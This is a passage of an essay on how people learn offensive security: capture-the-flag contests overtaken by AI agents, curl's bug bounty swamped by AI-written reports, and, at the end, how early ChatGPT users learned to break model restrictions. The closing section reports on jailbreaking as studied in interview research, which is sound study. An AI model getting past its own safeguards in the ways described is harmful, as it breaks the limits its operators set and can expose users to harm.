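The exercises were good at building up a technique in steps. One, Microcorruption, has students read a password stored in a program, then work out how the program uses memory, then overflow that memory, and then repeat the overflow with defences in place. All but one of the 31 exercises gave students hands-on practice using a technique. Only six explained when it would apply elsewhere, and five explained why.

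A student might break a simple cipher by trying every shift of the alphabet, and later crack a password by trying every word on a list. Both attacks work because there are few enough possibilities to try them all. A student who sees this can recognise the same weakness in a modern cipher whose keys are too short, but one who learned the attacks as two separate tricks probably won't.

Nineteen exercises also gave students no feedback beyond whether the flag was right, so someone who reasoned well but made one mistake got the same response as someone who guessed. Only five had students write secure code, because a program can't easily check whether a repair works. Only nine included anything as complicated as real software. Many organisers deliberately left out realism to keep students' attention on one idea, and Google's organisers said the searching that a real test requires could be mostly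 luck or take up most of a weekend.

The review recorded which practices each exercise used but didn't measure whether they helped students learn more, and some of the exercises have changed since 2019. But professional testers share its main criticism, that exercises rarely help students apply what they learn to real systems. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by Include Security, a company that tests software for clients, points out that a paid tester searches a huge system for many flaws, while a player follows a designed path to one. The tester also has to decide whether an apparent flaw matters, because data that seems exposed may be public on purpose. Testers must then write a report, and throughout the work they risk straying into a system the client never agreed to have tested.

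Like the Russian physicist working with sapphire, a player also knows that there is something to find, so contests are a good way to learn persistence. They are worse at teaching people when to give up on a whole system, because "there is nothing here" is never the right answer to a challenge. Paid testers find that answer the hardest to judge.

### Recruiters and spy agencies

Employers have long valued a high place in a contest. Some employers in the SANS survey use contests to check applicants' skills. The organiser of one exercise, Smash the Stack, told Votipka and colleagues that it finds new organisers by watching for players who progress quickly.

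China's government has gone much further. Cary and Benincasa (2024) list 54 annual Chinese contests, many with government sponsors, in *Capture the (red) flag*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They trace the system to a 2018 notice in which the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security encouraged other ministries to promote competitions. SentinelOne's *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)*, a summary of a conference talk, dates the first rules to 2017 and counts more than 150 different contests since then. That total presumably includes many that did not last.

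According to SentinelOne, the Chinese hacking group APT40 used contests at Hainan University to recruit hackers and to collect software flaws for its operations. The contractor iSoon also ran a contest before its internal files leaked. A commentary in Lawfare describes China's contests, bug bounties, universities, contractors and intelligence agencies as parts of one fairly well integrated system, which the state built more deliberately than anything in the United States.

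Intelligence services recruit from contests, which is good evidence that contests identify able people but weaker evidence that contests made them able. Chinese hackers of the 2000s had few contests or university courses. They gained experience in hacker groups that carried out real operations, according to RUSI, a British defence research institute. Some of today's winners might also have become skilled without contests.

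### The year the top fifty tied

A contest is useful to recruiters only if its results distinguish more skilled players from less skilled ones. Carnegie Mellon University has run picoCTF, a contest aimed at school students but open to anyone, since 2013. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed the university's records of six annual contests. In the latest, 14,286 people in 2,978 teams solved challenges 116,127 times over ten days. About 4,300 of the players were middle or high school students.

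The researchers looked closely at teams ranked 6 to 50, which they call the competitive tier.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams finishing within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

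In 2026 every team in the competitive tier solved every hard challenge. The top fifty teams had the same score, so the organisers ranked them by finishing time. One team finished in less than eight hours. The contest lasted fourteen days until 2024 and ten days after that.

Kearns and colleagues also measured how long after the opening the first team solved each hard challenge. The median was around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025, and 5 minutes in 2026. The mean fell from 309 minutes in 2021 to 29. Because only the fastest team on each challenge counts, a few automated teams could have produced these times without anyone else getting faster.

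The change went well beyond a handful of teams. The average share of the field that solved a hard challenge rose from between 5% and 7% to more than 18%. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one, compared with 20% to 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Among American school teams, the share rose from about one in five to one in two within a year.

Returning players, however, became less likely to improve. Of the 800 people who played in 2021 and came back in 2022, before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, the share of the field they beat. Of the 3,824 whose second contest came after 2023, only 41% did.

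Some players had clearly handed the work to AI agents. The logs show wrong flags arriving faster than anyone could type them. A few people wrote to the organisers to explain that their agents had picked up fake flags from websites and submitted them unchecked. Some wanted their disqualification overturned, and others wanted picoCTF to get the websites taken down.

### Whether the players learned less

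The university did not record which players used AI. Kearns and colleagues infer that AI was the main cause from the timing and by ruling out three other explanations. They say the challenges were no easier than before. Leaked answers usually cause a late burst of solves among lower-ranked teams, but in 2026 the solves came as soon as the contest opened. They also argue that if the field had become more talented, returning players would have improved as well.

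The first two arguments are reasonable, although the organisers are judging the difficulty of their own challenges. The third doesn't work, because a percentile depends on how everybody else does. If the same people entered two years running, each place one player gained would be lost by another, and the average change would be zero. Returning players can rise as a group only by beating newcomers. A player who solves 20 challenges one year and 25 the next would climb if most newcomers solved 10, but fall if most solved 30. Strong newcomers would have this effect whether their strength came from AI, better teaching or talent.

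If newcomers were about as good as returning players, roughly half of the returning players would improve, so 41% is not very low. The 84% needs explaining, and it comes from a single pair of years. The 2022 contest was unusual in having more challenges and an expanded beginner track, which could have shifted percentiles in either direction.

The two groups probably also contained different kinds of people, and Kearns and colleagues think it highly probable that the later one was broader and less specialised. With 800 people in the smaller group, a gap of 43 points is far too large to be chance, but a large sample can't correct for a difference in who came back. The later group also combines everyone who returned after 2023, even though the top teams' results changed sharply only in 2026. Splitting it by year would help, because if the players who returned in 2024 were already doing badly,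 the much stronger AI of 2026 can't be the reason.

Returning players after 2023 also improved less at hard challenges, which supports the more worrying reading because it is harder to explain by the way percentiles work. It fits the trials in which programmers and school students did well with AI and then worse without it. But picoCTF had no test without AI, so nobody knows whether its returning players had learned less. The university is also developing the courses and badges it proposes as a response, which gives it some incentive to find a problem.

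The evidence that AI caused the jump in scores is much stronger for another contest, BSidesSF, held at a San Francisco security conference, because players there described how they had done it. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that 16 of 688 teams tied on the maximum score in 2026. A year earlier, only the winner had come close to solving everything, according to Include Security. The firm's player, who finished fifth in 2025 playing alone, estimated that the same effort without AI would have come 75th in 2026. The top ten teams had automated the whole process. The winners set several AI models to work on each challenge at once, with another model passing useful discoveries between them.

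AI did well in the easier contests first. Anthropic entered its model Claude in several competitions, including picoCTF 2025, where it came 297th out of 10,460 teams (Anthropic, 2025). That spring it solved nothing in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifying round, which are much harder. AI may soon do well in the hard contests too. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026, OpenAI's models had beaten the most difficult simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built.

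### The argument over the ladder

Kabir thinks that open online contests are finished as a competition between people. Earlier models could solve many medium challenges from a single prompt, but the hard challenges still decided who won. Then agents became good enough that a team could start one on every challenge, leave them for an hour and work on whatever they hadn't solved. Teams that can afford more agents now finish sooner. Kabir also thinks that rules against AI don't help, because organisers can hardly enforce them on strangers competing from home.

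The scoreboard used to show even weak players some progress from one contest to the next. Now beginners who avoid AI see little reward for getting better, and those who use it skip the struggle that would have taught them something. Some people reply that AI is to hacking what engines are to chess. Kabir answers that chess players train with engines but may not consult them during a match. Others point to elite finals that AI still can't win, but teams reach those finals through easier qualifying rounds, which agents can play.

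Debono also writes that people create challenges partly to teach and partly to see how players attack what they have built. If a model solves a challenge as soon as it appears, the author gets no feedback and has little reason to spend months on the next one. If authors wrote fewer good challenges, beginners would have less to practise on.

Results from Hack The Box, a company that runs contests and practice systems, suggest that AI helps weaker teams most. In November 2025, the company gave the same 36 challenges to teams with and without AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. A human team solved all 36, and the best team with AI solved 32. In July 2026, an AI entrant came 18th in the finals of South Korea's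 Codegate contest, according to 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. Both contests took place before the strongest current models came out. The results fit Debono's description of AI having flattened the skill curve everywhere except at the very top, which makes it harder for players in the middle to rise.

Those who disagree say beginners can still learn from challenges. Kabir largely agrees, and recommends picoGym, picoCTF's practice library, and Hack The Box's practice systems, where nobody gains much by cheating. So the disagreement is mainly about how much the scoreboard mattered.

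picoCTF's own history suggests that many people never needed the contest. The 2019 event drew 39,349 participants. The university then left the challenges online, and by the time it closed the site in late 2020 there were 115,879 registered users and 2,227 classrooms. Registering isn't the same as learning, but teachers don't usually set up a classroom for the sake of a scoreboard. Votipka and colleagues also found that competition got in the way of teaching. Exercises that had begun as live contests were less likely to have a forum where students could help one another, because during the contest those students had been rivals.

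The practice platforms probably keep most of the teaching value, at least for people who would have practised anyway. People who needed the excitement of a contest to put in long hours may lose interest, and no study has counted them. Beginners have also lost a way of proving themselves to employers. A list of solved practice challenges is less convincing than a good contest result used to be, because even before AI could produce solutions, players had posted them for 27 of the 31 exercises in Votipka's review.

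### Playing in the same room

Organisers have tried several fixes, and the simplest is to bring the players together. National teams already compete this way, as at the European championship in Bochum, Germany, in October 2026 (B.T., *Det danske cyberlandshold misser podiet og får syvendeplads til EM*, 2026). At a final in Singapore in April 2026, 50 players had six hours for five challenges. A finalist writes in *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026) that the organisers had worked hard to make the challenges difficult for AI, and that meeting in person let them do things they could not have done online. But the 50 had qualified online, so the in-person final did not help any beginner who had lost to automated teams in the qualifying round.

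The most informative recent trial was *HFCTF 2026*, held in Quebec City at the end of October 2026. Hackfest advertised it as a 24-hour, on-site-only contest for more than 60 teams of six. The organisers set up separate scoreboards for players who used AI and those who didn't. In *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*, dax (2026), who leads the contest team, reports that twice as many people signed up to play without AI as with it. Players without AI no longer felt that they had to use agents to keep up, and feedback was very positive. The organisers plan something similar next year.

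Even in one building, somebody had to enforce the rule. The organisers rarely had to question teams, but some of the volunteers who had written challenges disliked doing so. Players also complained that they couldn't tell what counted as giving part of a challenge to an AI. Fewer than 250 people attended, and they had all chosen to travel to a hacking event, so their enthusiasm for playing unaided may not be typical. Teenagers who live far away and can't pay for the trip also can't attend an in-person contest, whereas open online contests used to suit them well.

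In a stricter version, players solve challenges live without AI. Debono suggests that they share their screens as they race, so that everyone can see how they do it. This works online and costs little, and because viewers see the dead ends that write-ups leave out, it might be the best teaching material. But somebody has to watch each player closely enough to notice a second computer that could be running AI, so the format suits a dozen finalists better than a field of thousands.

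### Finer scores and better questions

Debono's preferred fix is to score teams by comparing their solutions instead of only checking flags. In June 2026 Debono released a challenge built around a shooting game. Teams had to work out how the game communicated with its server and then write cheats and bots to beat other teams' bots. Every team could use AI, but a team could still win by spotting something the others had missed. Debono thought the results reflected each team's effort well. It isn't clear how to design similar challenges for cryptography or web security, and some teams put their effort into exploiting the rules of the game, which CTF players generally dislike. OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for people who want to try other ideas.

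Older formats with finer scoring have problems too. In king of the hill, the organisers run every team's program or strategy repeatedly and award points each round, so a team that starts late may never catch up. Hackfest tried it in October, and players complained that it tied up one team member for the whole event. Most preferred ordinary Jeopardy scoring. Attack-defence might resist AI better because opponents keep changing their systems, but it rewards large, well-prepared teams, which beginners seldom have.

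Finer scoring mainly helps to separate strong teams from one another. Beginners would gain more from having to explain their solutions, a requirement Carnegie Mellon is building into new formats. Votipka and colleagues had already recommended asking students why a solution worked, because this helps them apply the idea elsewhere, which was the main skill the exercises failed to teach. The explanations would also serve as a check on who did the work.

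A written explanation is a weak check now that an AI can produce one along with the flag. Talking to the player is much better, since an examiner can ask what they tried first or what would happen if the program were slightly different, but it takes time. Ten minutes with each of picoCTF's 2,978 teams would take about 500 hours, while the top fifty would take little more than a working day. For everyone else, the university's answer is small classroom contests, where a teacher knows the students and can question them directly.

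Some organisers have stopped trying to keep AI out and now test how well people use it. The student contest iCTF added challenges about AI agents in March 2026, according to UCSB's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026). In South Korea, finalists in a government contest that drew 1,040 people designed agents to solve security tasks autonomously (안, *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, 2026). Employers want people who can do this, but a beginner can get an agent working without being able to tell whether its answer is right, as the picoCTF players with the fake flags found.

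Employers can check an applicant's contest record themselves. An interviewer can ask the applicant to pick one challenge from it, describe the attempts that failed, and then try a small variation on the spot. This takes an expert half an hour, which is longer than reading a scoreboard but far less time than training the wrong person.

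## Bug bounty careers

Bug hunters look for security flaws in real products in return for rewards called bug bounties. Unlike contest players, they can't be sure there is anything to find. Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, pioneered bounties in 1995. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) lists Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense among the organisations that now run them. Hunters don't need to pass an interview, and many programmes promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Beginners can therefore attack systems that real customers use, which makes bounties look like the obvious way into the field for people no employer will hire.

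### One report from start to finish

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, and still leads its development. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that curl has perhaps thirty billion installed copies, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. He also writes about curl's security reports in unusual detail, and *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project handled them in September 2025, when it still had a bug bounty.

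Suppose a beginner suspects that when one website redirects curl to another, curl sends the user's password to the second site too. The beginner has to show that this happens, perhaps by running two small web servers on a laptop and recording what the second receives. Often the password never arrives, and the beginner learns how curl behaves. But someone who reads code for a month and finds nothing to test gets no feedback. That part of the code may have no flaw, or the beginner may have seen one without recognizing it, as the novice did on the shop's forgotten-password page.

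The beginner submits the report through HackerOne, a company whose website passes such reports to the software's owners. At curl, a team of seven experienced maintainers received it and usually replied within an hour. They tried the beginner's test and asked questions, such as whether the user had switched on an option that makes curl trust the second site, in which case curl was working as configured. This conversation is probably the most valuable part for a learner, because experts examine the learner's reasoning for free.

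According to *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024), the curl project received 477 reports in the first five and a half years of its bug bounty. The team confirmed 15% as vulnerabilities and classed 19% as ordinary bugs, meaning real faults that an attacker can't use. The other 65% were neither. Rejected reporters could still learn what the experts counted as a vulnerability, and the team still promises in curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to explain every rejection.

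A report can also be correct but earn nothing, because only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Later reports are duplicates. Beginners who submit a duplicate learn that their judgement was sound, but if the earlier report is still private, they can't compare it with their own or even check that it describes the same flaw.

When the team accepted a report, they worked out with the reporter exactly what triggered the flaw and how much harm it could do. The potential harm affected the payment, which was roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Stenberg writes that researchers normally rated their findings several degrees more severe than the team did. The team then wrote a fix and published it with the next release, at most eight weeks later, along with an explanation of the mistake and the code change that had introduced it. After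 that, the reporter could claim the money from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies.

The project also published the reports it had rejected, along with the discussion of them. Unlike most write-ups, these reports show failed attempts. A beginner can read a plausible argument for a flaw and then see how an expert refuted it.

### Scores and invitations

HackerOne keeps a reputation score for each hunter. The score drops when a program owner closes a report as "not applicable" but not when they close it as "informative", so some reporters argued with curl's team for the second label. Beginners make more honest mistakes than experts and have no earlier successes to offset them. They can open a new account, but so can people who send junk reports, so Stenberg found the penalty nearly useless for stopping junk.

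A good record can bring invitations to private programmes, where fewer hunters are searching, so a flaw is less likely to have already been reported. Hunters in Akgul's survey ranked these invitations fourth among the useful features of bounty platforms. To earn them, beginners have to find their first few flaws in public programmes, where they compete with everyone.

Some projects now read reports only from people with a track record. Node.js, which maintains widely used software for running web servers, has introduced a requirement based on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of someone's past reports. This is a reasonable defence against junk reports, but it can't distinguish careful newcomers from careless ones.

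Beginners with savings can build a record on programmes that pay nothing, then move on to paid ones later. One of Akgul's interviewees looked for unpaid programmes because flaws were easier to find there.

### Hackers compared with software testers

*Hackers vs. Testers* (Votipka, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) compares interviews with 15 hackers and 10 software testers. The hackers searched finished software for security flaws from outside the company, while the testers checked products before release as part of their job.

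Testers and hackers described much the same process. They gathered information about a program, worked out how it ran, decided which parts an attacker could reach, and tried things until something looked wrong. They differed mainly in which flaws they could recognise. Testers had learned mostly at work, often on a single product, and knew the kinds of fault that product tended to have. Hackers had also learned from contests, published reports, other hackers and attacks on many different programs, so they recognised more kinds of flaw. But testers could ask the developers what the code was supposed to do.

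This is some evidence against the idea that people need a job to gain adversarial expertise. A junior job on one product could even leave someone with too narrow a range. But the study rests on 25 interviews, and people who are curious about every kind of flaw may be more likely to become hackers in the first place. It also covers only hackers who had succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others read the same reports without succeeding.

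### What hunters value

Akgul and colleagues studied hunters in three stages. They asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their choices, had 159 rate the resulting 54 items, and interviewed 24. From the ratings they estimated a worth, π, for each item, such that the chance of a hunter rating item j above item k is

π_j / (π_j + π_k)

Money was the top benefit for bug bounty hunters, with a worth score of 0.191, and learning was second at 0.170. A hunter choosing between the two would put money first only about 53% of the time, but would choose learning over free merchandise 93% of the time. Hunters cared much less about reputation than earlier research had suggested, perhaps because many treated it as a way to get invitations rather than as a reward.

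Bug bounty hunters learned mostly from one another. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees mentioned reading published reports, and nine of these said the reports showed how someone else had approached the problem. Twenty-two said that hunters shared information, which is surprising because only one of them can be paid for each flaw. Eight had made professional contacts through hunting, and five of those went on to search for flaws with their contacts. This is fairly close to an apprenticeship, although nobody had to provide it and five interviewees complained that people did not always share anything useful.

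The need to earn can discourage the variety that helped the hackers in the 2018 study. Fifteen interviewees preferred programmes that used technology they already knew, because they found flaws there more easily. Akgul and colleagues argue that this preference doesn't have to limit learning, since hunters practise existing skills and then move on to related ones. That may be true of hunters who can afford a few unpaid weeks, but those who depend on the next payment have good reason to keep using techniques that have already earned them money.

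The biggest complaint was that programme managers answered slowly or not at all, followed by disputes over severity and payment. Both problems are worse for beginners than for experts. An expert who hears nothing for six weeks loses some money, but a beginner also gets no explanation of what went wrong and may repeat the mistake in ten more reports.

### How many people live from bounties

Akgul's survey also has some of the best available earnings data, although it describes the market around 2020. Of the 159 hunters who rated the items, 115 reported their yearly bounty income.

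| Yearly income from bounties | Hunters | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 33 | 29% |
| $1,000 to about $30,000 | 57 | 50% |
| About $30,000 to $75,000 | 13 | 11% |
| $75,000 or more | 12 | 10% |

Roughly one in five of the 159 bounty hunters earned what would be a full-time wage in a rich country. The share who could live on bounties may be higher, because 64 of the hunters lived in South Asia, where $15,000 goes much further. But most hunted part-time, and only 16 said they spent 30 hours a week or more on it.

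These hunters were also unusually successful. The researchers recruited most of them by writing to 586 people who had a public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, the two largest platforms, so nearly all had found at least one flaw. Only three had been hunting for less than a year. If one beginner in ten lasts long enough to have a report accepted, the 10% who earn $75,000 would be 1% of those who started. Nobody knows the true proportion, and Akgul and colleagues acknowledge there is no clear way to find people who tried and gave up.

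Payments from curl were just as uneven. By late 2024, Stenberg had counted 69 payments to 27 people, worth $84,260 in total. Harry Sintonen had earned 25 of them and 35% of the money. The published counts imply that 19 of the 27 had been paid once. Even Sintonen's $29,620 comes to about $5,400 a year, so a full-time hunter would need to earn that much from several programmes.

### Why curl stopped paying

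In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg writes that the bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 since April 2019. He ended it on 31 January 2026 because he could no longer stand the reports.

Many of the vulnerability reports sent to curl came from people who had asked an AI to find a flaw and submitted whatever it invented. By July 2025, about a fifth of the year's submissions were obviously of this kind, and only about 5% of all submissions were real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. Eight arrived in one week, which at those rates would have taken the team between 12 and 96 hours. Some team members had only three hours a week for curl.

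Stenberg hoped that people would stop inventing flaws if nobody paid for them. He decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because it would also deter people with real findings, who would include beginners without money. The project kept its policy of banning and publicly ridiculing anyone who sent AI-written junk. A beginner who trusted a chatbot could therefore be ridiculed in public, which is unlikely to encourage them to stay in the field.

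The money may not have been to blame. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous year, while reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg could not fully explain the difference.

The curl project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but found GitHub's reporting system so awkward that it returned to HackerOne on 1 March. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that the number of reports had dropped substantially once the payments stopped. curl has since changed its procedures several times but has not brought back the bounty.

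Other programmes had similar trouble. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled within three weeks in March 2026, and most were wrong or of low quality. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty programme in April for the same reason and said it hoped to relaunch it.

### Real flaws in large numbers

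The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting submissions in March 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that it had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% towards repairs. HackerOne, which ran it, said AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could deal with them, so the old division of the money no longer made sense. Node.js has also paused its bounty because it lost its funding.

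curl stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were false, whereas HackerOne was worried about accurate reports when it paused the Internet Bug Bounty in March. News accounts tend to treat these as the same problem. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) gives curl's withdrawal as an example of the overload behind HackerOne's pause. Removing the reward or requiring a good record can discourage false reports, but neither helps much with accurate ones, since a project that ignores them leaves its users exposed.

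By the time of the pause, curl had the second problem too. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March, when reports became mostly very good and almost all showed signs of AI. Stenberg informally asked other maintainers, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had noticed the same thing. A daily.dev summary of the post puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about the same as before the junk reports arrived.

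The work became so heavy that the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. August was quiet, but Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 16 October that curl had published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release that month. In his letter of 24 October, he reported about ten new reports a day and another 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

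A developer on the curl team signed the project up for a free scanning service run by Anthropic. On 5 November the service sent an email listing 45 vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report got the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about.

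| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | One or two a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | 15–16% |
| Late October 2026 | About ten a day for several days | No figure |
| 5 November 2026, Anthropic's scanner | 45 in one email | 11% |

By late 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in all the years it ran a bug bounty, and had paid for none of them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for an October talk, describes a bounty as a way of persuading people to spend time and energy looking for flaws. If an AI can do the searching overnight, a project has much less need to pay people to do it.

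Checking reported flaws was more of a bottleneck at curl than repairing them. Stenberg's slides say that the team takes between hours and days to decide whether a reported flaw is real, but that a repair is usually quick once the flaw is confirmed. He also quotes a calculation by Contrast Security, a software security company, about an AI scan of a business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking the findings would have cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan.

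Valid reports are still a minority across the industry. According to HackerOne's own figures, cited in The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, the company received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, up 76% on a year earlier, and roughly a quarter described a flaw that an attacker could use. Junk reports remain a problem for many programmes, although they have almost disappeared at curl.

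### What is left for a novice to find

AI has made it much easier for a novice to produce a good report. A proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real, used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, but now takes "a prompt or two", according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). AI can also explain an unfamiliar protocol when no expert is available. One of Akgul's interviewees had to learn GraphQL, a language for requesting data, to look for flaws in one program, and could probably learn it in an afternoon now.

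People using AI also found flaws in curl that a very strong model had missed. Stenberg notes in *The pressure* that the first scan with Anthropic's Mythos found a single low-severity flaw. Yet in May, halfway to the next release, the project already had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish. The reporters may have directed their tools cleverly, or so many people may have run so many searches that some were bound to succeed. The figures count reports rather than people, so they don't show how many of the successful reporters were new to security.

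However, the easy flaws are now found quickly. A beginner's first success traditionally came from reading about a published flaw and looking for the same mistake elsewhere, which four of Akgul's interviewees mentioned. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who now do this as soon as curl announces a repair. A beginner who reads the announcement after work is probably too late. Several people running the same tool will also find the same flaw, so a beginner who adds nothing to the AI's search is likely to submit a duplicate.

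An accepted report no longer shows that the reporter understood the flaw. Stenberg suspects that some people who send curl AI-written code changes can't explain them because they don't understand them. His letter of 14 August mentions that the project banned a researcher whose AI seemed to have badly misled him. Anthropic's trial with junior programmers suggests that people who let AI do the work will learn little even when they succeed.

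Beginners also get less feedback. In 2025, a beginner's report to curl arrived with three or four others that week and went to seven experts. By October 2026, it could be one of ten that day, and the experts were exhausted. Curl's old process taught beginners for free, but only because the experts had time to ask them questions. AI took that teaching away by generating more reports than the experts could discuss, which it could do without replacing beginners.

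But curl has also created a new way to practice. Since 26 October 2026, the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public to share the work. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that each new report is labelled as not yet judged, and that anyone may comment until the team decides. A learner can read such a report, write down a verdict with reasons, and compare it with the team's a few days later. This is much like confirming a colleague's finding on a red team, and it takes up nobody else's time if the learner only reads.

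Judging reports is also useful practice because AI is still poor at it. Of the Anthropic scanner's 45 findings, 41 were real faults, but it labelled all of them vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that AI still can't tell exactly where an ordinary bug ends and a vulnerability begins, but that human reporters never could either. The line has also moved, because the team has become stricter about flaws that no real user would meet. Beginners can pick up this collective tacit knowledge by watching the team argue about cases.

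AI has probably made bounties less useful as a way into security work and more useful as a next step. People who already understand a technology can use AI to search far more of it than before, while those who understand nothing can get a report accepted, and perhaps even paid, without learning much. This conclusion depends heavily on curl, whose code anyone can download and scan. Company websites may leave more for beginners to find, because outsiders usually can't see the code and attacks have to stay within the programme's rules. Bounties for attacks on AI models are newer still.

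### Who pays for the learning

Bounties avoid the problem Becker described because the owner of a product pays only for results, and hunters bear the cost of their own training. Akgul and colleagues cite an earlier interview study by a non-profit research organisation that criticised bounties as gig work for similar reasons. Their own interviewees described irregular income and stress, but also the freedom to choose their hours.

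Bug bounty hunters risk working for nothing, as a rough calculation from curl's figures shows. The project paid $84,260 for 477 reports, an average of only about $177 each because most earned nothing. If a report took 20 hours to research and write, hunters would have averaged less than $9 an hour, not counting time spent on searches that never led to a report. Good hunters earned far more than this, and beginners usually earned less. In a junior job, the employer would have paid them for unsuccessful work too.

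Beginners may not be able to use their successes to get a job, because some programmes forbid hunters to publish what they find. A hunter with five accepted reports under such rules can show an employer a score but can't explain how they found the bugs.

The platforms argue that hunters gain more than money from bounties. HackerOne and Bugcrowd publish annual surveys in which hunters name education among their reasons for taking part, and Bugcrowd has offered free lessons. Akgul and colleagues regard the surveys as marketing, but their own study supports the point about learning. It gives less support for the value of the lessons, because hunters rated the platforms' teaching materials well below the chance to read other people's reports. Stenberg, who had more reason to complain than most, still told The Stack that bounties had been good for open source.

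Whether the arrangement is unfair depends a good deal on who is hunting. More than half of the hunters in Akgul's survey hunted for ten hours a week or less, and a student who enjoys the search and sometimes earns $500 has little to complain about. Weeks of unpaid searching are a much more serious problem for someone trying to pay rent while learning the trade, and more beginners will be in that position if employers point to bounties instead of hiring juniors.

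Seven of Akgul's interviewees thought programmes should pay for effort as well as results, which would move some of the risk back to the companies. Paying for effort was already difficult because companies can't see how long someone searched, and it is much harder now that anyone can generate hundreds of lines of careful-looking analysis in a few minutes.

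## How people learned to attack language models

When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, hardly anyone had experience of attacking a computer system by talking to it. A few large companies already had teams that attacked machine-learning software, but that work usually took specialist knowledge. Anyone who could type could try to make ChatGPT break its rules, and people were soon posting their successes on Twitter and Reddit. Because there were almost no experts to learn from at first, AI red teaming is a useful test of whether beginners need them.

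### The first winter

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, held in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers approached those who were most active in online discussions, then asked each one who else to talk to. The job titles included distinguished engineer, penetration tester, game designer and artist, and one person did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, two had no education beyond high school, and one had dropped out of community college. A few worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time because they were curious or thought it was fun. One admitted to the "banal" reason of wanting to be hired to do it.

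The activity had no settled name yet, and the interviewees used at least 25, including "adversarial prompting" and "alchemy". They also struggled to describe their skill. One said that a lot of it was "being able to make snap judgments about what techniques will work". Another rejected the word "toolbox", because people know what their tools do, and compared the methods to a pile of unlabelled powders and potions. After the first interview, the researchers realised they would learn more by watching, so they began asking people to share their screens and talk while attacking a model.

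This sounds a lot like tacit knowledge, but some of it may have been luck. A model can answer the same request differently each time, and most interviewees kept no orderly record of their attempts. Someone who remembers the successes and forgets the failures will think their intuition is good whether or not it is. A study of 92 people by Yu and others, which Inie and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. Even participants without technical training could get past a model's restrictions, but those who rated their own knowledge of such attacks highly tended to succeed more often. This suggests that beginners could do useful work immediately but still had more to learn.

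### A group chat in place of a mentor

One interviewee guessed that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active. Somebody would post something strange, and the others would adopt the idea or change it and post it back. The interviewee compared this to improvised theatre. People were careful to credit one another. Some collected other people's examples and added explanations, and everybody else, including the companies that made the models, came to use these collections as references.

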